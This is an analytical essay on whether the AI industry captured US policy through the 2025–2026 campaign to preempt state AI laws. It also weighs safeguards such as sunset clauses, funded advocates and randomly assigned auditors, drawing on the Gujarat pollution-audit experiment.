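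### Safety claims as an argument against oversight

David Sacks complained that fears about safety would lead to rules that only large companies could afford. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, raises nearly the opposite concern. According to Tran and colleagues, it shows that technical claims about AI safety can divert oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

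For example, a bill might require independent auditors to test models for dangerous abilities. A developer could object that giving outsiders access would make the model easier to steal, and offer to run the tests itself under an industry standard. If the committee agreed, the developer would be following rules that it and its competitors could rewrite.

The security risk might be real, so the committee would need to ask whether another arrangement could deal with it, such as having auditors work on offline computers at the developer's premises. If the developer rejected that too and could not explain what danger remained, its objection would look more like resistance to oversight than concern for safety.

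### What companies know that regulators need

Companies often know things that nobody else does, and legislators who refused to listen to them would write worse laws. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs showed a weakness in the compute threshold that legislators had chosen. Ignorance can also hinder enforcement. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements for years, partly because enforcement officials didn't understand what was happening.

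Useful information often comes mixed with advocacy. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress expertise along with arguments that favored the company.

The same advantage lets companies withhold information. Another expert complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Legislators therefore have good reason to ask companies for facts, but should check them where they can. They have less reason to defer to companies on what the law should be, because an engineer may know best how long a safety test takes but is no better placed than anyone else to decide how much risk the public should accept.

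### Signs to look for in a bill

#### Who supplied the figures

The first step is to trace each important number to its source. A witness, a senator and a newspaper may all cite the same estimate, which makes it seem better supported than it is. The trillion-dollar figure that Ashli Watts gave at the hearing on the SECURE Data Act came from ITIF, which supports preemption. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the committee had relied on that figure after receiving a better one.

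Party loyalty can also explain a committee's choice of sources. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Furnas and others on the scientific papers cited by committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties. Both sides cited only 5% of those papers. A Republican committee might therefore rely on a business-friendly study even if no company had pointed the committee to it.

#### Which options never appeared

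Readers can find options that the committee never discussed by comparing the bill with state laws, earlier federal bills and written submissions. For example, a hearing on data brokers might omit California's system for deleting a person's data from all of them with one request. The staff may have considered the system privately and rejected it for good reasons. The omission would be more suspicious if several groups had proposed the system and the committee had invited only its opponents to testify.

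The earliest records are often the most useful. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before a first draft may matter most, because that is when policymakers decide how to frame the problem. For the SECURE Data Act, this makes the written submissions to the Republican working group more informative than the public hearing.

#### Whose definitions the bill adopts

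A bill can adopt an industry's view of a problem as well as its wording. Ari Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021), which Leach quotes, describes technology executives presenting privacy as a matter of personal control at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. Legislators who accept that view will tend to write rules about consent and opting out. Those who think the problem is that companies collect too much data are more likely to limit collection, as Maryland did.

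Individual definitions are easier to check. A reader can replace a definition in the bill with one from a state law and see who would gain or lose. Replacing the SECURE Data Act's definition of a sale with California's, for example, would hurt companies that trade data for services instead of money. The reader can then check whether any of those companies proposed the federal definition, or whether the sponsors took it from a state law that companies had helped write.

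## The campaign to preempt state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Several technology companies publicly asked the federal government to override state AI laws before any bill to do so existed. The campaign that followed is therefore a good case to apply the whole checklist to. It began with a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill and continued with a defence bill, an executive order and the AI bills of 2026.

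### The moratorium in the budget bill

The idea seems to have come from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank for which Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. The institute receives some of its money from Google and Amazon, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That December a bipartisan House task force suggested pairing preemption with a strong federal standard. Its co-chair, Jay Obernolte, told a conference two months later that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

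In early 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until the country had national standards. Requests varied among its members and other companies, some of which had changed their approach by June.

| Company | Request in early 2025 | Position on the moratorium by June 2025 |
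|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" federal framework | Its chief lobbyist publicly backed preemption |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | Lobbied for it |
| Google | Preemption, with one national framework for frontier models | Lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Preemption of state restrictions on developing models | Marc Andreessen shared posts supporting it |
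| Amazon | Complained of a "growing patchwork" but did not explicitly request preemption | Lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Lobbied for it |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Opposed it |

The House passed the budget bill, including the moratorium, by a single vote in May. The moratorium was broader than most of these requests. It covered many uses of AI as well as the development of models, and it would have run for ten years even if Congress never adopted national standards. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have displaced.

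An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said the largest companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it would look greedy. An unnamed consultant to the moratorium's opponents said it had gone much further than the companies imagined. Neither account shows who gave the House its text.

Most companies left the public argument to trade associations. On 9 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent senators a letter supporting the moratorium, signed by well over a hundred business groups. Most were local chambers, and the others included the Meat Institute and an association of oil producers. They argued that conflicting state rules would harm small businesses most. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, also lobbied for the moratorium, according to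 PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the Financial Times. American Edge, which has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, bought advertisements.

Amodei disagreed in The New York Times. He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because it would stop states from acting and put no national policy in place.

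#### Bargaining in the Senate

Supporters chose the budget bill because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget from such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of $500 million in new broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this, then reopened her decision. The revised text made clear that a state would risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme only if it took some of the new money.

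A state could then have kept its AI laws by refusing the new grants, but this would have been harder for some states than others. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from the existing programme, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. Poor rural states, many of them Republican, also had more reason to want new broadband money.

Republicans could lose only three of their senators' votes, and at least four Republican senators had expressed reservations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against unauthorized AI imitations of musicians. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium.

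Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company might still have challenged them. Blackburn pulled out and joined Democrats in proposing to delete the whole provision. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the compromise's failure and said President Trump had called it "terrific", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

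The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium early on 1 July 2025. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* records that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against deletion, so even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had been defending. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because its supporters had little reason to go on record for the moratorium once they knew they would lose. They tried again within five months.

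### The defence bill

The AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited form of preemption that summer, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In November, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and House majority leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill (NDAA), which Congress almost always passes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) describes administration officials and technology lobbyists pressing lawmakers at the same time. Trump urged Congress to "put it in the NDAA" or pass it separately.

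Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. The super PAC Leading the Future planned a three-week campaign for preemption. Nathan Leamer, who ran its advocacy arm, said existing laws on fraud and product liability were enough to deal with harm from AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. On this view, Congress could override state AI laws without writing any AI-specific protections.

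Trump endorsed the defence-bill plan shortly after Leamer visited the White House, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. But if Cruz's account is accurate, Trump had already supported a five-year moratorium in July. He may therefore have agreed with Leamer before the visit, which would make the timing weaker evidence of capture.

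The opposition ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and included child-safety groups and members of the defence committees. Matsui (2025), a House Democrat from California, pointed out in a letter against the proposal that leading AI companies accepted the approach of her state's SB 53.

The companies lost again on 2 December, when Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Insurance Journal, 2025). By then Leamer had endorsed a fuller federal framework than his allies would have accepted six months earlier, so the opposition had increased the concessions needed for a deal.

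### The executive order

Nine days later Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. A draft had circulated in November, while the defence bill was still being negotiated. The order tells federal agencies to pressure the states, but Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that it does not cancel any state law.

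| What the order called for | What came of it |
|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | The department set it up on 9 January 2026 |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March | Commerce had still not published it in late April |
| A plan to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws | The plan depends on the list |
| A federal disclosure standard and a policy statement on consumer law | Neither agency had taken final action by the summer |
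| A proposal for legislation | The White House released a framework in March |

The order also lists exceptions for child safety, data centres and other AI infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI. These appear in the section on legislation, where they restrict what the White House may propose to Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, instead treats them as limits on the whole order.

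The broadband threat could matter more than the July 2025 offer because it does not depend on a state choosing to take new money. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* reports that states were due to have about $21 billion left after paying for their networks, and the draft order targeted this money. But until Commerce names the offending laws, a state cannot tell whether it is at risk.

#### Colorado

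On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. The company argued that the law compelled speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, treated people unequally and was too vague. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Three days later, on a joint motion, a federal court suspended enforcement of the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June.

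The court had not decided whether the law was constitutional, and Colorado was already planning to replace it. A working group set up by Governor Jared Polis proposed a narrower law in March after about six months of consultation, so the group must have started before Trump signed the order. When the Justice Department joined the suit, the Miami Herald (2026) reported that legislation was expected within days. Polis signed the new law on 14 May. It replaces the duty to guard against discrimination with disclosure requirements, and takes effect in January 2027.

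The department's argument also differed from the industry's usual complaint. The order accuses states of burdening interstate commerce, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department did not mention effects on other states in its complaint. Instead, the department argued that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate by making them prevent unintended differences between groups. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon attacked laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

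#### Minnesota

In July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of realistic images that add intimate body parts to a picture of someone. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI argued that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department supported the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

This time the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The ruling, issued on 4 September, gives little indication of whether the ban is constitutional. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

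#### The response of other states

By the summer of 2026, no court had struck down a state AI law on the grounds set out in the order. States had enacted 109 AI-specific laws by early July, according to a count cited by Secure Privacy, though at a slower pace than in 2025. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) describes states adding AI regulations despite Trump's warning.

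The slowdown may have happened because the order frightened some legislators, or because states had already passed their easiest bills. Researchers could compare states that rely heavily on federal broadband money with similar states that do not. If the first group withdrew many more AI bills after December 2025, the threat probably had an effect even though Commerce had not carried it out.

### Congress in 2026

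The White House released its legislative framework in March. Nguyen reports in *Big Tech's last-ditch push for federal AI preemption before midterm elections* that lobbyists then hoped Congress would pass preemption before the midterms, while the White House tried to tie it to child safety. Concerns about child safety had helped defeat the moratorium, so including it might win back some Republicans.

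Obernolte's June draft with Lori Trahan offered federal safety duties in exchange for three years of preemption. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The industry opposition counts against the idea that companies dictated the text, though some may have objected to the duties and still wanted the preemption clause. The sponsors narrowed that clause in the FRONTIER Act in July.

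In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By September he was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reports that they disagreed over who should run safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

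In 2025 Cruz had tried to stop state regulation without adding any federal safety duties, but he was now discussing a bill that paired preemption with a duty to prevent catastrophes and a power to block releases. Any company that wanted preemption would have to accept much more federal regulation.

Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium, circulated a draft bill, and Amodei later conceded that its preemption provisions were too broad. By then, Trahan had proposed making the FRONTIER Act's standards a minimum that states could exceed instead of a maximum, so some of the pressure was shifting towards preserving state powers.

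### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and will take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the elections to bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, but not an end to the differences between state laws.

Bills that have not passed by early January lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, and Cruz will no longer control the Senate committee he used to promote the moratorium. A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules in return now has almost no chance of passing Congress.

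A strict federal law would also be difficult to pass. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill. The most likely route is a trade in which one side accepts some preemption and the other accepts real federal duties. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* identifies the period between the midterms and the next primaries as the best time for such a deal, because politicians become less willing to compromise as elections approach.

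As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempted state AI laws. The executive order remained in force after the elections. Democrats could question officials about it or try to block funding to carry it out, but only the president, the courts or a new law could set it aside.

### Did policy move away from the public interest?

Obernolte's standard, that Congress should not replace state rules with nothing, is a good benchmark because supporters of preemption can accept it. By that standard, the moratorium was a bad proposal. It also fails the stricter test of whether each state duty would have a federal equivalent.

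A committed deregulator could reject both benchmarks and argue that most state AI laws do more harm than good. But none of the published cost estimates shows that ten years without those laws would save more than it cost. The moratorium would also have suspended laws that many of its supporters liked. Cruz's attempt to exempt child-safety laws shows that he saw this problem.

The Senate removed the moratorium and the defence bill passed without preemption, so the campaign did not change the law. States kept their powers, as they probably would have if neither measure had been proposed.

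Under the executive order, the Justice Department now helps companies challenge state AI laws, and states have to consider whether regulating AI might cost them broadband money. The harm so far seems modest. Colorado's residents lost the protection that the state's AI law would have given them from 30 June, but the state was already rewriting the law. Minnesota's ban survived the first attempt to suspend it.

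The order could do much more harm if it succeeded, depending on which laws courts struck down. Suppose a state law costs companies $20 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm. If a court struck it down, the public would lose the net benefit of $30 million, because the order puts no federal duty in its place. Striking down a useless law would cost the public nothing and could save it money.

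### Did the industry cause the change?

There is strong evidence that companies sought preemption. They had requested it in writing before the House text appeared, and TechNet had specifically asked for a moratorium. The evidence that they determined what officials did is weaker, because several other explanations fit some of the events.

A belief in deregulation fits the moratorium well, and in one respect better than company influence does. OpenAI, Google and TechNet all mentioned some kind of federal framework or standard, but the moratorium had none. Someone who thought governments should leave AI alone would have seen no need for one. Sacks called the ban the "correct small government position". Not all conservatives who believed in small government agreed, since many thought Washington should not overrule their states.

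Competition with China could explain why officials wanted fewer rules on frontier models, but not why they would suspend state laws on rent-setting software or deepfakes, which have little to do with that competition. Companies and officials both used the China argument, so it is also hard to tell who persuaded whom.

Trump's priorities best explain the order itself. He had publicly demanded one national standard, and he could sign an order without Congress. The Colorado case also fits his administration's opposition to diversity programmes better than it fits the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. But a president's priorities can result from lobbying. Sacks came from venture capital, and Trump has close relationships with the chief executives of leading AI companies.

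The Commerce and Justice departments may have better evidence in their files, which are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. A message from a company suggesting a state law for Commerce's list, followed by a draft that included that law, would be much stronger evidence than the date of a White House visit.

### The verdict

The case for capture is strongest in the executive branch. After Congress twice refused to override state AI laws, the president pursued much of the same goal through an executive order. A former venture capitalist led the effort from the White House, while companies with billions at stake lobbied for it. The order gives the public no new protection in return. By August 2026, the Justice Department had supported the same company in two lawsuits. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order defies voters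 in Republican and Democratic states alike. The pressure to preempt state laws also lasted more than a year, which fits Carpenter and Moss's expectation that capture is consistent or repeated.

The best case against calling this campaign regulatory capture starts with the companies' failure to get preemption through Congress, even though the president and the leaders of the majority party supported them. The proposals then became stricter for the industry. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, so the industry never had a single demand. Trump acted on views he held openly, and no court has yet accepted the main argument of his executive order. Colorado's governor had begun seeking a weaker law without any pressure from the order.

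The case against a finding of capture is much stronger for Congress. The moratorium and the defence-bill proposal were attempts to obtain a harmful policy, but both failed. Critics were right to publicize who was lobbying for them, but a proposal that was rejected is not a captured law. The 2026 bills are still proposals, and the changes made to them show that opponents of broad preemption also had influence.

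Capture is a plausible but unproven explanation for the executive order. Companies probably helped put preemption on the president's agenda, but the public evidence does not show that he would have acted differently without them, and most of the harm is still only threatened. This finding would change if the Commerce Department withheld money from a state because of a useful safety law and the department's records showed that a company had chosen the target.

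## Safeguards against capture

Congress can make a bill harder to capture without first proving that anyone has captured it. Moss and Carpenter think judicial review, public comment periods and the press already provide much of the protection against capture, which may be why strong capture seems rare. They also say research on prevention is at an early stage. Most of the evidence comes from comparing agencies or studying individual laws after the fact. The main exception is auditing, where economists have tested a reform in a large experiment.

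### Safeguards in the text

A federal floor keeps a weak rule from lowering protection in states with stronger ones. It also lets researchers keep comparing stricter states with the rest, as they did with air fares and mortgages. But a court can turn a floor into a ceiling by finding that a state rule obstructs a federal plan, as the Supreme Court did in the airbag case. A drafter can reduce that risk with a sentence such as "A State may enforce a stricter requirement unless a company cannot comply with both." The bill would still need common forms to cut duplicate paperwork.

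A sunset clause limits how long a bad bargain can last. In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several aspects of credit reporting until 1 January 2004. Just before that date, it passed a law that made the bar permanent but also gave people a free credit report every year. The deadline probably helped consumers get that benefit in return.

A renewal vote also gives companies another chance to lobby, possibly when most voters have forgotten the issue. To give opponents evidence to use, Congress could ask GAO for a review a year before the vote that compares incidents, compliance costs and the number of new companies in states with and without stricter rules. The sunset should end only the preemption. In the June 2026 draft, the audit duty would lapse on the same day, so people in states without their own audit law would lose that protection.

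Enforcement by state attorneys general guards against a federal agency that stops doing its job. Moss and Carpenter cite the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who argued that dividing oversight among several regulators makes collusion more expensive. Suppose lobbying has left a federal agency with only a 20% chance of bringing a deserving case, while 20 attorneys general each have a 10% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

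*1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%*

The real figure would be lower, because attorneys general follow one another's lead and belong to the same two parties. The same calculation applies to cases that should not be brought, so businesses have a fair reason to dislike having many enforcers.

Dividing oversight can backfire if the officials' main problem is a lack of knowledge. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in very complex industries, even well-meaning regulators depend on companies for information. Moss and Carpenter infer that splitting the work among smaller offices could make each one more dependent. A bill could address this by giving state attorneys general access to the federal government's test results and technical staff. It could also let a state's lawsuit resume if the federal case that paused it made no progress for six months.

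If preemption begins only when the federal rule is in force, companies are always bound by either state or federal rules. The SECURE Data Act roughly does this by starting preemption and federal enforcement on the same date. But a fixed date may arrive before the agency has hired anyone. It would be safer to start preemption after specific events, such as a final regulation and the first completed audits. Opponents of preemption might then try to delay the regulation, and an agency under pressure might declare itself ready too soon. The bill should therefore name events that a court can verify rather than rely on an official's opinion that the agency is ready.

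### Money and technical staff

An agency has a reason to please the companies it regulates if their fees fund its budget and they can switch to another regulator. Critics said this of the Comptroller of the Currency. Congress could remove that motive by making every covered developer pay a fee fixed by law. It could fund the agency from general taxes instead, but companies could then lobby Congress to cut the budget. The argument for independent funding is mostly about incentives, since nobody has shown that fees changed the Comptroller's decisions.

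Wei and colleagues write that government and civil society urgently need technical capacity. An agency that can test a model itself does not have to accept the developer's description of it. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of three federal public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of their industries, which Cuéllar attributes partly to their own scientific expertise. The comparison is only suggestive, because gun politics differs from the politics of food and medicine in many other ways.

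The Commerce Department has a small AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

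The centre has also lost some of its distance from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. A company that wanted a lenient test could now appeal to political officials instead of persuading engineers, though this does not show that any company has influenced a test. The White House may simply want better coordination on national security.

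A bill could give the centre a separate budget, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish its results with dangerous details removed. The duty to publish would be especially useful because outsiders would notice if the reports stopped.

### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods temporarily bar former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. The ban lasts two years for senators and one year for House members and senior congressional staff. The research on former Senate aides suggests that clients pay for access, which a ban could interrupt, but it does not suggest that a longer ban would produce better laws.

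A former official who is banned from contacting their old agency can still tell a colleague whom to call and what to say. One academic interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI to judge which jobs create a conflict. An ethics officer might clear someone for a "research" job without realising that it involves advising the company on a rule that person wrote. Better training would help, as would banning former officials from advising on specific rules they worked on.

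### Disclosure and consumer advocates

Publishing drafts and meeting records would provide much of the evidence that lobbying reports leave out. A bill could require the agency implementing it to publish, within two weeks, any wording a company proposes at a meeting and the names of everyone who attended. Congress would have to change its own rules to apply the same requirement to its committees.

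In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some secrecy may be justified, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. Publishing a list of the changes each company requested would not create that risk.

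Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would be slightly effective, while another pointed to the existing lobbying disclosure law as a success. Disclosure works only if somebody reads the records and can act on them. Moss and Carpenter describe how Congress passed the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after revelations about the Love Canal site filled the national news. Few clauses in an AI bill will produce a story vivid enough to get similar coverage.

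Funded consumer advocates can read regulatory documents when journalists have no reason to. Congress could create a public office to represent consumers before the agency, or give grants to independent groups. Daniel Schwarcz's research, which Moss and Carpenter summarize, suggests that such programmes work best when the representatives share a clear focus and combine expertise with public legitimacy. An advocate with two lawyers and no engineers would struggle to challenge a developer's claim that a safety test is impossible. A hostile Congress could also abolish or underfund the office.

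Susan Webb Yackee's work on the Department of Transportation suggests that comments from state officials can also counter those of businesses. An AI bill that displaces state laws could require the federal agency to consult those states and explain in writing why it rejected any of their advice. State officials already know the subject, and unlike the staff of a new consumer office, they don't depend on Congress for their jobs.

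### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Auditors can give an agency information that it lacks the staff to collect, but they may be reluctant to upset the company that hired them. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its most polluting factories, which from 1996 had to submit yearly pollution audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

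All 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors took part. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a reform with four parts:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings had been.

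Under the old arrangement, readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. The reform cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, about 80%. Average pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

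Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings.

A simple inequality helps explain why the reform worked when the older rules had not. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if:

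*p × L > g*

Here *p* is the chance that someone checks the work and exposes a false report, *L* is what the auditor would then lose, and *g* is what the auditor gains by pleasing the client. Suppose a favourable report would win an auditor $1 million of repeat business. With a 20% chance of exposure, the auditor has a financial reason to stay honest only if exposure would cost more than $5 million. Random assignment shrinks *g*, because the client can no longer choose to rehire the auditor. Repeat readings raise *p*, and paying auditors for accuracy raises *L*.

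Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each part contributed, because every reformed plant received the whole package. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. A second team can check whether a pollution reading is correct, but two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model could meaningfully help someone build a weapon. A second team could still rerun the same tests on the same version of the model, which would at least expose invented or selectively reported results.

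### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers that companies training frontier models should have under the accord: internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

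*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical controls. An auditor may therefore start work before the company has decided what standard to meet, and there is no deadline for finishing any audit.

| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | White House Accord |
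|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The AI company |
| Who repeats the auditor's tests | Nobody routinely | An independent agency, for 20% of readings | Nobody specified |
| Penalty for inaccuracy | Loss of certification, on paper | Lower pay, from the second year | None specified |

The accord most resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but is weaker in one respect, because Gujarat certified its auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then declare them sound, or agree to examine only the parts that work. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from strict standards, but the gaps she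 describes are real. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones, and the price of an audit in Gujarat supports that argument.

The accord could still do some good. Six companies with reputations to protect may choose serious auditors, and an unfavorable report to an independent board committee might delay a dangerous release. The accord would do harm if Congress treated it as a reason not to pass a binding law.

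Trahan's November proposal is closer to the Gujarat reform, because the government would assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose them. That should reduce the reward for leniency. The Gujarat experiment combined assignment with central payment and repeat tests, so it can't show how well assignment would work alone, and a drafter who wanted to copy its success would include all three. The House bills would license auditors, but Gujarat's certification rules did little good while plants still hired their own auditors. The bills would also protect auditors from most lawsuits, which makes it more important that auditors can lose their licences for bad work.

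If only eight firms can test the most capable models, an evaluator assigned to one developer this year may hope to sell it consulting services next year. Barring evaluators from other paid work for any covered developer, perhaps for two years after an evaluation, would reduce that temptation. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies would give them better access, but they might come to share their hosts' assumptions. Wei and colleagues heard a similar worry about auditors who attend the same events as people in the industry. Regular rotation would help, but it would replace people just as they had learned how a company works.

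### Delay, expertise and rival interests

Some safeguards slow regulation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that wider consultation takes time and that AI develops quickly. Companies can also use safeguards for their own benefit. Judicial review allows courts to strike down captured rules, but developers can also use it to delay good ones, and they usually have more lawyers than consumer groups do.

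Delaying preemption keeps state laws in force until the federal rule is ready, which gives companies that want relief from those laws a reason to help the agency finish it. If preemption starts at once, they may prefer that the agency never finishes. Another remedy, which Moss and Carpenter attribute to Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, is for the White House office that reviews regulations to examine agencies' failures to act as well as their actions. That office covers many industries, so it should be hard for any single one to capture, though a president could still use it to protect favoured companies.

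Safeguards can also drive out expertise. An engineer might refuse a two-year government post if it meant a five-year ban from working at any AI company, but a one-year ban on contacting former colleagues would deter her much less. Wei and colleagues suggest attracting people to government careers with better pay and working conditions, and McCarty recommends career paths that don't depend on the regulated industry. The government will probably never match what AI companies pay, but it doesn't need to hire as many people.

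Other interests can capture the safeguards themselves. Stigler's work on occupational licensing suggests that established audit firms could lobby for qualifications that only they have and for audits that nobody needs. Congress could let universities and nonprofits qualify as auditors, and could require that auditors be judged by how well their results hold up when others repeat the tests. Consumer groups may also take money from a company's rivals, so they should have to disclose their funders when they propose changes to a rule. The independent commissions in Novak's history were a safeguard too, and companies soon tried to influence them. Moss and Carpenter compare capture to a chronic disease that needs continuing treatment.
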